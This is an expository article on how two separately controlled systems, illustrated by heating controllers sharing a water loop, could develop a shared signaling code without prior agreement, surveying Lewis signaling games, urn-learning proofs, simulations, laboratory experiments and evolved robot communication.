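# How Separately Controlled Systems Could Come to Share a Signaling Code over a Physical Channel Without Agreeing on One

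## Physical channels, signals and what "no prior agreement" means

A signaling code links what one party knows to what it does, and links that action to how a second party responds. For most codes between machines, an engineer writes a protocol that both devices follow. But a code can also arise without a designer, as did the dance honeybees use to signal the way to nectar. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), tried to explain how words could get their meanings by convention when the first speakers had no language in which to agree on them. A similar puzzle arises for two machines that have different owners and whose only link is a part of the physical world they share.

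Suppose two adjoining buildings share one hot-water loop, and each has its own heating controller, north and south. Each controller can open a valve to lower the pressure in the loop, close it to raise the pressure, and read a pressure gauge. No data cable connects them. Every hour, each controller forecasts whether demand in its own building will be heavy or light. South would run better if it had north's forecast, because it should warm its tanks now if north is about to draw heavily and wait otherwise. North would benefit from south's forecast in the same way. Nobody has programmed either controller to interpret the other's valve movements.

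### The loop as a channel

A physical channel is a physical quantity that one system can change and another can measure. The loop's pressure is a channel, but the air temperature in north's boiler room is not, because south has no thermometer there. Modulation means varying such a quantity so that its values or their timing stand for messages. When north opens a valve to fill its radiators, the pressure changes, but this is not modulation because the change doesn't stand for a message.

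Electrical engineers have worked out a close relative of the heating loop. Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues (2015), in *Power Talk*, showed in simulation how one power converter can send bits to another over the direct-current line that both of them feed, by nudging the line's voltage. Converter A aims at a voltage v_a and converter B at v_b, and the control software of each imitates a resistance, r_a or r_b. With a load of resistance r, the line settles at

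v* = (v_a/r_a + v_b/r_b) / (1/r_a + 1/r_b + 1/r)

A raises v_a to send a 1 and lowers it to send a 0, and B measures the resulting line voltage. But B can misread the signal when the load resistance r changes, which happens as people switch things on and off. Suppose both converters are set to 48 volts, both imitated resistances are 0.5 ohm and the load is 10 ohms. The line then sits at 46.83 volts. Raising v_a by half a volt lifts the line to 47.07 volts, and lowering it by half a volt brings the line to 46.59, so B can tell a 1 from a 0 by comparing the voltage with 46.83. If the load's resistance halves, the same two settings give 45.95 and 45.48 volts. Both are below the old threshold, so B reads every bit as 0.

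To correct for this, A sends a "pilot", its normal voltage, so that B can reset its threshold, and encodes each bit as a pair of levels, high-then-low for 1 and low-then-high for 0. If a load change pushes both levels of a pair to the same side of the threshold, both converters can detect the failure because A measures the same line as B. A then repeats the pilot.

The designers specified everything that makes this voltage readable: the length of a time slot, the pilot, and the rule that high-then-low is a 1. The heating controllers have only the pipe, which may also be a worse channel. *Power Talk for Multibus DC MicroGrids* (2016) points out that the earlier work assumed a single line on which every unit observes the same value. In a larger grid, each unit's measurement depends on the settings of all the controllers, the impedance of the lines and the random loads. Pipes have friction,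 so north's and south's gauges may also give different readings for the same valve movement.

### Cues, pushes, signals and codes

At six in the morning the pressure drops because north's tenants are showering. If south's controller has learned that such drops come before a morning of heavy water use, it can warm its tanks when it detects one. The drop is a cue, meaning that an observer can learn from it although nobody produced it to inform anyone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on signals gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp helps a wolf pick out easy prey.

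A signal is a change that a sender produces because of its effect on an observer, who responds to it for that reason. Biologists usually define signals in terms of evolution. The encyclopedia cites John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition, which requires both the act and the response to have evolved for their roles, but it adds that selection can happen through individual learning as well as through genes. Scott-Phillips's wording in *The evolution of communication* suits machines even better. In a signal, both the action and the reaction are designed for the exchange. The action is a cue if only the reaction is designed for it, and what Scott-Phillips calls coercion if only the action is.

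Coercion is easy to overlook on a shared pipe. When north opens its valve to heat its radiators, south's pump speeds up to hold its own pressure. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* distinguishes this kind of push from a signal because the push was not selected for its effect on the other party. If north's controller has instead learned to open the valve because doing so makes south's pump work harder, the action is coercion. It is still not communication, because south's reaction exists to hold pressure and not to respond to north's signals.

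North also causes a drop at half past five, before any tenant wakes, by opening a bypass valve for one minute. It does this because south warms its tanks after such drops, which benefits both buildings. South warms its tanks because the drops have come before mornings of heavy demand. These two reasons make the drop a signal, even though it may look exactly like the showers on the gauge. If south stopped responding, the showers would continue, but north's controller, if it keeps learning, would sooner or later stop producing the half-past-five drop.

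A code consists of a mapping from what the sender knows to physical changes and a matching mapping from those changes to the receiver's responses. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* retells Lewis's standard example, Paul Revere's ride in the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea, and Revere prepares the defense to match. One for sea and two for land would have worked equally well, provided that Revere switched too. In the loop, North could likewise lower the pressure before heavy demand and raise it before light demand, or do the reverse. If the two controllers use opposite codes, the receiver responds incorrectly every morning.

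### Four problems between a pipe and a code

South's gauge moves all day, and nothing about its movements marks some of them as meant for south. So somebody, or something, has to notice that there is a message. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come near this problem. They trained pairs of software agents by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, in a maze. The sender knows which of two exits is the right one, and the receiver, in another room, has to leave by it. Only working phone booths connect them, and neither starts out with the booths' location. Lo and colleagues split the task into discovering the channel and then using it. During discovery the agents earn extra reward for mutual information between the sender's actions A and the receiver's observations O,

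I(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O),

where H measures uncertainty. If north opened or closed its valve at random and south's gauge always showed which, I would be one bit. If the gauge showed nothing, I would be zero. The two-stage method did better than the existing algorithms that the researchers compared it with. They also picked a learning rule for the discovery stage under which, in theory, no code can form, so that a sender standing in the booth should have no preference between its two possible hints. Finding a channel and having a code are therefore separable. But high mutual information only establishes that north *can* move south's gauge, and noticing a message takes more than that.

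A pressure trace has a level, a rate of fall, a starting time and a duration. Any of these could carry the message, and an engineer's guess about which ones will matter can be wrong. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated robots in 40 populations over 25,000 generations. A sender could find food at one of five sites and then meet a receiver in a "nest", where it could emit a signal of variable amplitude. The researchers expected amplitude to carry the location, but fixing it left performance almost unchanged (0.471 against 0.472, measured as the share of time the receiver spent at the food). Shifting the signal's start hurt performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and constraining its duration hurt performance in 21.

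The likely reason is that senders got back to the nest sooner when the food was near. Their arrival time was already a cue, and receivers evolved to exploit it within a generation or two of its appearance. When the researchers removed the cue by forcing senders to move at a constant speed, amplitude codes did evolve and worked better (0.510), but populations took on average 42 times as long to outperform what they could achieve without communication. This fits Scott-Phillips's prediction that communication should grow out of existing cues or coercion, since an action and a reaction that depend on each other are unlikely to appear at the same moment. The evidence comes from one very simple simulated world, but it suggests looking for the beginnings of a code on the loop in how north's heating already affects the pressure, rather than in the feature an engineer would have picked.

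Once the feature is settled, the systems still have to match its changes to meanings. Two forecasts and two distinguishable changes allow two one-to-one codes, four of each allow 24, and n of each allow n! codes. If all the changes take the same resources to produce, the payoffs give no reason to prefer one code to another.

A correct match does not guarantee that each side can count on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, each learns that the others know, and that the others know that she knows. The controllers may be like the students before anyone speaks. Both follow the same code, but neither has grounds to rely on the other to follow it, so one unusual morning could be enough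 for either to drop it.

### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

David Hume used the example of two men rowing a boat to explain how such mutual reliance gets started. The boat makes little progress unless they pull in time. As Lepore and Stone describe the case, the rowers match their strokes through small adjustments, without discussing the pace, and their expectations come to match too.

It is tempting to call this a tacit agreement, as John Locke did with society's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records the difficulty: somebody has to say in what respect things are *as if* the parties had agreed, and for language even the imagined meeting makes no sense. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of elders without speech assembling to choose the word for a cow. Lewis therefore defined convention with no mention of agreement, explicit or tacit. A regularity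 R in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following things are true, and are common knowledge among the members:

1. All members follow R.
2. Each member expects the rest to follow it.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, so long as at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, is such that everyone would prefer all to conform to it, so long as at least all but one did.

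Lewis later relaxed this to allow for exceptions. On the loop, R might be "lower the pressure before heavy demand, raise it before light demand, and read the gauge accordingly", and R′ the reverse. The third clause fails if north can gain hot water by faking a heavy forecast. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. If a factory burned R into the firmware of both controllers, they would have a working code, but on Lepore and Stone's reading of Lewis they would not have a convention, because neither could have conformed to anything else. The same goes for honeybees if their dance is innate. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis's account that people can live by a convention while believing that no alternative exists. His example is an isolated society that takes its own language to be the only possible one.

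For Lewis, common knowledge of a fact requires a public basis, which is a state of affairs with three properties: each member has reason to believe that it obtains, it gives each member reason to believe that the others also have reason to believe that it obtains, and it indicates the fact in question. Members must also have reason to credit one another with the same standards of inference and the same background information. These conditions produce an endless series of reasons to believe (north has reason to believe that south has reason to believe that north…), but nobody has to work through the series. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because nothing guarantees that what is "known" in this sense is true.

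For a controller, a "reason to believe" can only mean data and an inference rule that together yield the conclusion. A winter's record of early drops followed by heavy mornings could serve as the basis. But south cannot see what north's gauge recorded, and two controllers may generalize differently from the same record, with one linking the drops to heavy demand and the other to Mondays. It is also disputed whether a working code needs common knowledge at all.

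### Five agreements that may be missing

Saying that two systems share a code "without prior agreement" can mean at least five things. The weakest is that they never explicitly agreed on it, which is true of Hume's rowers and of nearly all natural language.

A stronger claim is that the systems had no joint training before the encounter being evaluated. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) call this case zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their agents train separately and meet once, with no data on each other's behavior. But the paper frames the problem as which learning rule independent designers should all adopt, so an agreement about method remains.

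The same setting also removes shared labels for the options. Neither agent can assume that "option 3" refers to the same thing for its partner, just as the makers of north and south may number their pressure bands differently. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalized this condition in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and proved that the optimal learning rule has to include a common way of breaking ties between equally good but incompatible policies. The learning algorithm therefore still contains an arbitrary agreement. They propose a stricter test in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

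Two further senses concern what went into the systems. They may have no shared training data, meaning that they learned from separate records, or no shared weights, meaning that the numbers training sets inside their neural networks differ. Systems that share weights also share a training history, but two makers can train quite different networks on the same building logs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on common ground draws a distinction among people that carries over fairly well. Two friends have common ground from events they experienced together, while two pediatricians who have never met have it from their profession. Systems trained together are like the friends, and systems that share only training data are like the pediatricians.

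| Case | What is missing | What is present |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's rowers | Explicit agreement | Practice in the same boat |
| Converters in Angjelichinoski and colleagues | Joint training | A code written in advance |
| Robots in Bernard and colleagues | Explicit agreement | Thousands of generations of joint selection |
| Agents in Hu and colleagues | Joint training, shared labels | A common learning rule and a common description of the task |
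| Two copies of one model, one in each building | Explicit agreement, practice together on the loop | Weights, training data, labels |
| Two makers' controllers trained on the same logs | Explicit agreement, joint training, shared weights | Training data |

Disputes over whether two copies of one model had "agreed" on a code are therefore often about which column to read. Even two controllers that lack all five kinds of agreement would have something in common. Both are meant to keep a building warm, and both gauges show a drop in pressure when somebody draws water.

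## Lewis signaling games and how a code forms by trial and error

David Lewis studied codes like Paul Revere's lanterns with a small game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who can act on it. His players chose their strategies rationally and had common knowledge of their situation. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts, Brian Skyrms later kept the game but replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple kinds of learning. Skyrms's version suits the two heating controllers better because it doesn't require them to reason about each other's expectations.

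### States, signals, acts and a common payoff

The game has n possible states of the world, some number of signals, and n acts. In each round, state i occurs with probability p_i. The sender observes the state and chooses signal j with probability σ(j|i). The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses act k with probability ρ(k|j). Act i is right in state i and wrong in every other state. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they have a common expected payoff, which equals their chance of success:

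U(σ, ρ) = Σ_i p_i Σ_j σ(j|i) ρ(i|j)

Here σ is the sender's strategy and ρ is the receiver's. A strategy is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

On the loop, let north be the sender and south the receiver. The states are north's two forecasts, heavy and light. The signals are a drop and a rise in pressure, and the acts are warming the tanks and waiting. Two pairs of strategies always succeed:

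1. North lowers the pressure before heavy demand and raises it before light demand. South warms its tanks after a drop and waits after a rise.
2. North raises the pressure before heavy demand and lowers it before light demand. South warms its tanks after a rise and waits after a drop.

These are the game's signaling systems. With n states, n signals and n acts, there are n! of them, one for each one-to-one code, so a game with eight states has 40,320. They are still a small fraction of the possible pairs of pure strategies. Each player has n^n pure strategies, so only 2 of the 16 pairs are signaling systems when n is 2, and only 6 of 729 when n is 3.

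The table gives the chance of success for all 16 pairs on the loop, where h is the probability of a heavy forecast.

| North's strategy | South warms after a drop, waits after a rise | South waits after a drop, warms after a rise | South always warms | South always waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop for heavy, rise for light | 1 | 0 | h | 1 − h |
| Rise for heavy, drop for light | 0 | 1 | h | 1 − h |
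| Always drop | h | 1 − h | h | 1 − h |
| Always rise | 1 − h | h | h | 1 − h |

### Pooling and partial pooling

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a signaling system, any change by one player alone makes both worse off. But the table also contains worse equilibria. If heavy and light forecasts are equally likely, and north always raises the pressure while south always waits, they succeed half the time. North can't improve on this because south ignores the gauge, and south can't because the gauge reads the same whatever north has forecast. In this kind of equilibrium, called pooling, north uses one signal for both states, so south learns nothing about the forecast.

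How much pooling lowers the success rate depends on the probabilities. If demand is light on nine mornings out of ten, a south that always waits is right 90 percent of the time without reading the gauge, and a perfect code could add only 10 percentage points.

With three states, the players can also get stuck partway. Let north forecast heavy, moderate or light demand, each with probability 1/3, and let it make three pressure changes: a drop, a rise and a short pulse. South can warm all its tanks, warm half of them, or wait. Suppose north sends a drop for both heavy and moderate demand, and picks at random between a rise and a pulse for light demand. South waits after a rise or a pulse. After a drop it warms all its tanks with probability q and half of them with probability 1 − q. Their chance of success is

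(1/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) + 1/3 = 2/3,

whatever q is. The drop is a bottleneck, because it stands for two states, while the rise and the pulse are synonyms. It would be enough for north to reserve the pulse for moderate demand. But if north alone makes this change, south still waits after a pulse, and north gains nothing. If south alone starts warming half its tanks after a pulse, it is wrong every time, because north still sends pulses only before light demand. They would have to change together.

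### Learning with urns

Researchers usually start from a simple learning rule in which each player chooses an option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. Urns are a common way to picture this. North has one urn for each forecast, and each urn starts with one "drop" ball and one "rise" ball. South has one urn for each pressure change, and each starts with one "warm" ball and one "wait" ball. In every round, north draws a ball from the urn for its forecast and makes the change written on it. South draws from the urn for the change it reads on its gauge and performs the act written on the ball. Both put their balls back. If south's act was right, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If the act was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

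North and south always add balls at the same time, so four counts describe all four urns. For instance, the number of "drop" balls in north's heavy urn equals the number of "warm" balls in south's drop urn. Here is one way the first six rounds could go, with heavy and light forecasts equally likely.

| Round | Forecast | Pressure | South | Right? | Heavy–drop | Heavy–rise | Light–drop | Light–rise | Chance of success next round |
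|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | heavy | drop | waits | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | light | drop | waits | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | heavy | rise | warms | yes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 4 | light | rise | warms | no | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 5 | light | drop | waits | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.587 |
| 6 | heavy | rise | warms | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.625 |

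Neither code has an advantage until round 2, when a light forecast, a drop in pressure and a decision to wait happen to coincide. North now lowers the pressure before light demand two times in three, and south waits after a drop two times in three. Because of this one chance success, a round 3 success that fits the code "drop for light, rise for heavy" has a probability of 25/72, about twice the 12/72 probability of a success that fits the opposite code. If south had happened to warm its tanks in round 1, the opposite code would have gained the advantage.

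The success in round 2 also lowers the chance of success on a heavy morning from 1/2 to 5/12, because south is now less likely to warm its tanks after a drop. Round 3 makes up for this when a rise before heavy demand succeeds.

An early lead can be lost, but each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so a large lead is hard to overturn. If the counts for the losing code stay at one each, the chance of success is 83 percent when both counts for the winning code are 10, and 98 percent when they are 100.

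### What the proofs establish

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that in the game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process makes the share of successful rounds tend to 1 with probability 1. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each of the two codes forms with probability 1/2. Other starting contents change these odds, but a code still forms.

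The proof follows the four ball counts, each divided by their total, as a point that moves in smaller and smaller steps. On average the point follows a differential equation. A certain quantity can only grow along the equation's paths, which rules out endless cycles. The equation has rest points at the two codes and on the surface where

Q = x(heavy, drop) · x(light, rise) − x(heavy, rise) · x(light, drop) = 0,

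with x for the share of each kind of ball. On this surface north lowers the pressure equally often before heavy and light demand, so the gauge carries no information. The urns start there. But the average motion pushes Q further from zero on whichever side it happens to be, and the process has no chance of settling on the surface. In the six rounds above, the first success made Q negative, and it stayed negative.

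Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners could end in partial pooling when there are three states. Their simulations suggested so, but learning was so slow that an apparent end state might have been temporary. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of equally likely states. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, though not always to its maximum. The possible outcomes can be drawn as clusters of states and signals, with a line joining a state to a signal if the sender never stops using that signal for that state. Any pattern in which every state and signal has a line, and every cluster contains only one state or only one signal, has a positive probability of being the final one. States that share one signal together produce only as many successes as one state would, so the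 final success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. With three signals for three states, it is either 1 or 2/3.

Urn learners can reach a signaling system without having any thoughts about each other, so a working code does not need common knowledge. As Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out, the learners may not even know that they are playing a communication game. Their code would not be a convention by Lewis's definition, however, because neither learner expects anything of the other.

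Models of evolution give much the same picture as models of learning. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, survey both. The standard evolutionary model, the replicator dynamics, describes a very large population in which successful strategies spread. If x_i is the share of strategy i, π_i its average payoff and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

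dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄).

Simon Huttegger proved that with two equally likely states, nearly all starting populations evolve one of the two codes. If one state is more likely, some range of starting populations evolves receivers that always choose the act for that state. Huttegger and Pawlowitsch showed that with three or more states, there is always a range of starting populations that ends in partial pooling, where some states share a signal.

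A little mutation can change these outcomes. In a model with two unequally likely states and separate populations of senders and receivers, almost every starting point leads to a code if both populations mutate at the same rate. For some other ratios of the two rates, a population of receivers that nearly all ignore the signal is stable. The urn results apply more directly to north and south, which are two individuals rather than two populations. But the failures appear in both kinds of model, so they are unlikely to be specific to the urn model.

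### How often simulated learners fail

In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran urn learners for a million rounds at a time and found that the probability of partial pooling is not negligible. With three equally likely states, 9.6 percent of runs failed to approach a signaling system, rising to 21.9 percent with four states and 59.4 percent with eight. A run failed if its overall success rate was below 80 percent, though his breakdown of the eight-state runs suggests that the cutoff for that game was 87.5 percent. In one failed three-state run, the receiver's urn for the shared signal held 206,214 balls for one act and 126,805 for another, and the success rate was 66.6 percent.

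More rounds help only up to a point. In the four-state game, 95 percent of runs were below the bar after 1,000 rounds, 32 percent after 10,000 and 22 percent after a million. Of 100 runs that lasted 100 million rounds, 19 were still below it. For controllers that learn this way, slowness is as much of an obstacle as partial pooling. If north and south play once an hour, 1,000 rounds take six weeks, 10,000 take about 14 months, and a million take 114 years.

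All of Barrett's runs did better than chance, and he conjectured that urn learners with at least as many signals as states never settle below a success rate of one half. The later theorem by Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès implies that the conjecture is false for five or more states. With five states and five signals, four states can share one signal while the other four signals all indicate the fifth state, which gives a success rate of 2/5. Such outcomes must be rare, because none of Barrett's 1,000 eight-state runs finished below one half.

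Unequal probabilities do more damage. Barrett varied them in the three-state game, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that approached a perfect code | Success rates in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 2/3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | mostly 0.8, some 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 0.9 or 0.8 |

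In the last row, 37 of the 100 runs ended at 0.8, which the receiver could have reached by ignoring the signals. Heating demand is rarely evenly spread, so the lower rows are probably closer to what two controllers would face. The controllers would often do quite well without having a complete code.

Small changes to the game or the learning rule prevent many of these failures. One change is to add spare signals. In batches of 200 runs, a fourth signal cut failures in the three-state game from 12 percent to 1.5 percent, and a fifth eliminated them. The resulting codes contain synonyms. Another change is to remove a ball after each failure, which raised the share of successful four-state runs from 78 to 99 percent. Removing two balls instead produced only 76 percent, because the penalties then interfered with learning from success.

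Imperfect memory helps too. When Barrett multiplied the weight of every kind of ball by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each round, all 100 runs of the three-, four- and eight-state games approached a perfect code. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes a similar effect in simulated populations whose children learn signals from their parents. Many of these populations stop at partial pooling, but fewer do as learning errors become more common, because the errors move them out of that state. However, Barrett found no benefit from merely adding noise to the sender's signals.

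*Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) traces the failures to how the urns divide up what a player has learned. When north draws from its heavy urn, the contents of its light urn have no effect, so nothing stops both from filling with "drop" balls. Shearer's alternative gives north an urn for each signal, filled with balls for the states. When the forecast is heavy, north first draws from the drop urn. If the ball is marked "heavy", north lowers the pressure. If not, it tries the rise urn in the same way, and if that fails too, it does nothing. South goes through its possible acts by the same procedure. Once the drop urn is nearly full of "heavy" balls, north seldom lowers the pressure for anything else. It also seldom reaches the rise urn on heavy mornings, so synonyms die out as well.

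Shearer proved that such learners reach a signaling system with probability 1 whenever there are as many signals as states and every state has a probability above zero. In a five-state simulation where one state had a probability of only 1.3 percent, 99.1 percent of 10,000 runs had a better than 99.9 percent chance of success after ten million rounds. The rule needs little memory or calculation, but each player must try its options in a fixed order, and doing nothing must be allowed. Partial pooling also occurs under many other learning rules and in models of evolution, but Shearer's proof shows that a simple rule can avoid it, so Barrett's failure rates are not a limit on learned codes in general.

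### Students in a laboratory

Adam Smith supposed that two people who had never learned to speak would begin to form a language by making particular sounds for particular objects. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab*, tested a much simpler version of this on students at the University of California, Irvine. Each of the 20 sessions had six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles throughout. In every round, a computer paired each sender with a random receiver and showed the sender a symbol such as @ or !. The sender chose another symbol, such as # or %, to send. The receiver saw only the symbol that was sent and had to pick the original. Both then learned what had happened in their own pair, but not in the other five.

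In ten sessions, students played the two-state game in two blocks of 60 rounds, with new symbols and different probabilities in the second block. In the other ten, they played the three-state game for 60 rounds. The researchers did not tell the students the probabilities. Students received $7 for coming, plus $4 for each success and $1 for each failure in two randomly selected rounds of each block. To keep any one code from standing out, the researchers used symbols with no natural order and shuffled their positions on the screen.

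| Game | Runs | Runs that reached a signaling system or came close |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Two states, 0.7 and 0.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Two states, 0.9 and 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Three equally likely states | 10 | 3 |

With two equally likely states, most students were following a common code by round 30, though few groups were perfect. One sender kept sending the same symbol in both states even though all the receivers had learned the code. When the more common state had a probability of 0.7, the seven successful groups were right about 90 percent of the time in the last ten rounds, while receivers in the eighth always picked the more common state. At 0.9, four groups failed. One pooled completely and two nearly did. In the fourth, receivers responded differently to the two signals although the senders were hardly distinguishing the states, a combination that is not an equilibrium.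 A sender sees the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds at 0.9, so some of these groups may have needed more rounds.

As the theory predicts, codes formed in the two-state experiments when the states were equally likely, and pooling became more common as their probabilities grew less equal. The three-state results agree with the theory only in part. Bruner and colleagues expected most groups to reach a signaling system and a few to end in partial pooling, because an earlier computation had found that 4.7 percent of starting populations evolve toward partial pooling. But seven groups reached neither. Most of those seven did better than the one in three expected from guessing, and they were still improving when the session ended after sixty rounds, which was too few to show where they would have settled.

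Plain urn learning does not explain how quickly the students learned. Bruner and colleagues simulated 12 urn learners under the same conditions, which needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95 percent of the best possible payoff in the two-state game with equal probabilities, and 43,993 in the three-state game. Unequal two-state games were also harder than the three-state game for the simulated learners, but easier for the students. Different starting weights might speed up the urns, but they could not supply the students' everyday experience with language. The instructions also called the sender's choice a "signal", although they avoided the words "sender" and "receiver". The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can settle on a code without discussing it, but weaker evidence about how they do so.

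### What the game takes for granted

In the game, north always sends and south always receives, but on the loop south also has forecasts that north could use. A separate urn process for each direction could produce two codes, and the same drop might mean heavy demand in one and light demand in the other. Shearer simulated agents that take turns as speaker and hearer and use a single set of urns for both roles. The agents arrived at the same code without any outside reward, but both could see the context and used it to guess what the other meant.

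The players in a Lewis game also have a common interest. Huttegger and colleagues examine a game without one, in which the receiver wants to match the state but the sender prefers the same act in every state, as north would if it always gained from warm tanks next door. When signals are free, the only equilibria are pooling ones. By one calculation, a small population in which mutations are extremely rare would still spend 57 percent of its time signaling perfectly. That share shrinks as the population grows, and the mechanism depends on individuals copying one another, which two controllers with different owners don't do.

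A code forms only over many rounds, and each player has to find out whether each round succeeded. Urn learners start by guessing, so they are right half the time in the first round. Once the demand arrives, south can detect whether it was right to warm its tanks. North cannot observe south's tanks, so its urns would never change without some other sign of success, such as steadier pressure in the loop an hour later.

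Finally, the players start with a fixed set of signals. South has one urn for a drop and one for a rise, and draws from one of them in every round. The learning rule includes no step for deciding which movements of the gauge count as signals.

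## How a physical change comes to be recognised as a message

Before a controller can learn what a change in pressure means, it has to recognize that the change is meant to inform it. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) calls the property of being a signal "signalhood" and points out that almost all earlier experiments and models had made it obvious in advance. Some gave participants a channel that carried only messages, others fixed who would send and who would receive, and others supplied the list of possible signals. The urn game does all three, so its learners never have to work out that something is a signal.

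### One half without the other

Suppose north begins to dip the pressure for one minute before heavy mornings. South has never responded to one-minute dips, so north gains nothing and its learning rule eliminates the habit. Or suppose south begins to warm its tanks after one-minute dips. North doesn't make those dips specifically before heavy mornings, so south wastes heat and loses its habit too. The review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes the same problem in robots that engineers evolve to communicate. A signal or a response is neutral or harmful without the other, so the automatic design process easily discards it.

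*How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) analyzes the problem mathematically. In its model, a state in which the two parties don't interact is evolutionarily stable, so communication can fail to appear even when both would gain from it. The parties can leave that state if either the signal or the response already exists for some other reason.

In ritualization, the action exists before it becomes a signal. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, give the example of animals that left their territory to urinate. Their urine was a cue to where the territory ended, and it later became a way of marking the boundary. *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* describes a further step called emancipation, in which a new trigger replaces the display's original one. North's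 bypass valve would be an example, since it produces the kind of drop that used to come only from showers, but does so before dawn in response to a forecast.

In sensory manipulation, the receiver's reaction exists before the signal. Quinn, in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), mentions a water mite whose males court by moving their legs rapidly. This sends vibrations through the water, and females already respond to vibrations because they use them to locate prey. On the loop, north's coercion of south's pump could become a signal in this way, but only if south also came to benefit and kept its reaction for that reason.

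Biologists seem to find more cases of ritualization than of sensory manipulation. One explanation, from the 2012 model, is that sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions. An animal that produces a cue must already benefit from the action, regardless of how others respond, but an animal that already reacts to one stimulus may not benefit from reacting the same way to a new one.

In Blythe and Scott-Phillips's simulation, agents live on a grid with scattered food, and each has a lamp. Each agent inherits four numbers that control how often it uses its lamp (b), how closely the lamp follows the presence of food (c), how often the agent moves (m), and how strongly it heads for other agents' lamps (d). The product A = bc measures the action, and R = md measures the reaction. Communication exists when both are close to 1. To set deception aside, the researchers let each agent see only the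 lamps of agents with the same four numbers.

When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, and the numbers of the most common type never rose above 0.1. Communication did emerge when the agents started with either the action or the response, and more readily when they started with the action. One reason is that while nobody uses a lamp, mutation can break the link between lamp and food without any disadvantage to the agent, so the first lamps to light up may mislead others. When Blythe and Scott-Phillips fixed this link in place, communication became more likely. The other reason is that moving around is useful by itself, because a wandering agent sometimes finds food, while a lamp brings no benefit until others respond to it. When they gave lamp use the same private benefit as wandering, the two starting points led to communication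 about equally often.

The simulation made it easier for a code to form in one respect. If agents already lit their lamps at food, only m had to rise from zero, because agents that moved at all would head straight for other lamps. If agents already followed lamps, only b had to rise. The failures among agents that started with neither behaviour are therefore more informative than the successes. These failures also fit the results from Bernard and colleagues' robots, whose codes formed much faster when they could build on a cue.

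### Robots with wheels and proximity sensors

Quinn investigated whether communication could evolve among robots that had no equipment for it. He simulated pairs of Khepera robots, small cylinders with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect objects less than 5 cm away. Each pair started within sensor range and had ten seconds to move 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact. A robot that simply drove off would lose its partner at once. Neither robot could tell which way the other was facing, because a cylinder looks the same from every side. One therefore had to lead and the other follow, but nothing in the setup determined which robot would lead.

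Quinn evolved populations of 180 robots for 2,000 generations and tested each robot with many partners from 45 starting positions. The robots solved the task in 27 of his 30 runs. In the run he describes in detail, both robots begin by turning counterclockwise. The first to face its partner drives up close and stays there, rocking back and forth. When the second robot has turned far enough, it backs away, and the first follows it. The close approach therefore determines which robot leads and which follows.

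The same small neural network produces both roles. As a robot turns, a sensor on its left side detects the partner first. If the partner is close enough to saturate that sensor for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses. If it isn't, the robot keeps turning until a front sensor detects the partner, and then drives forward. (From a few starting positions the two robots line up at nearly the same time, and a more complicated procedure decides between them.)

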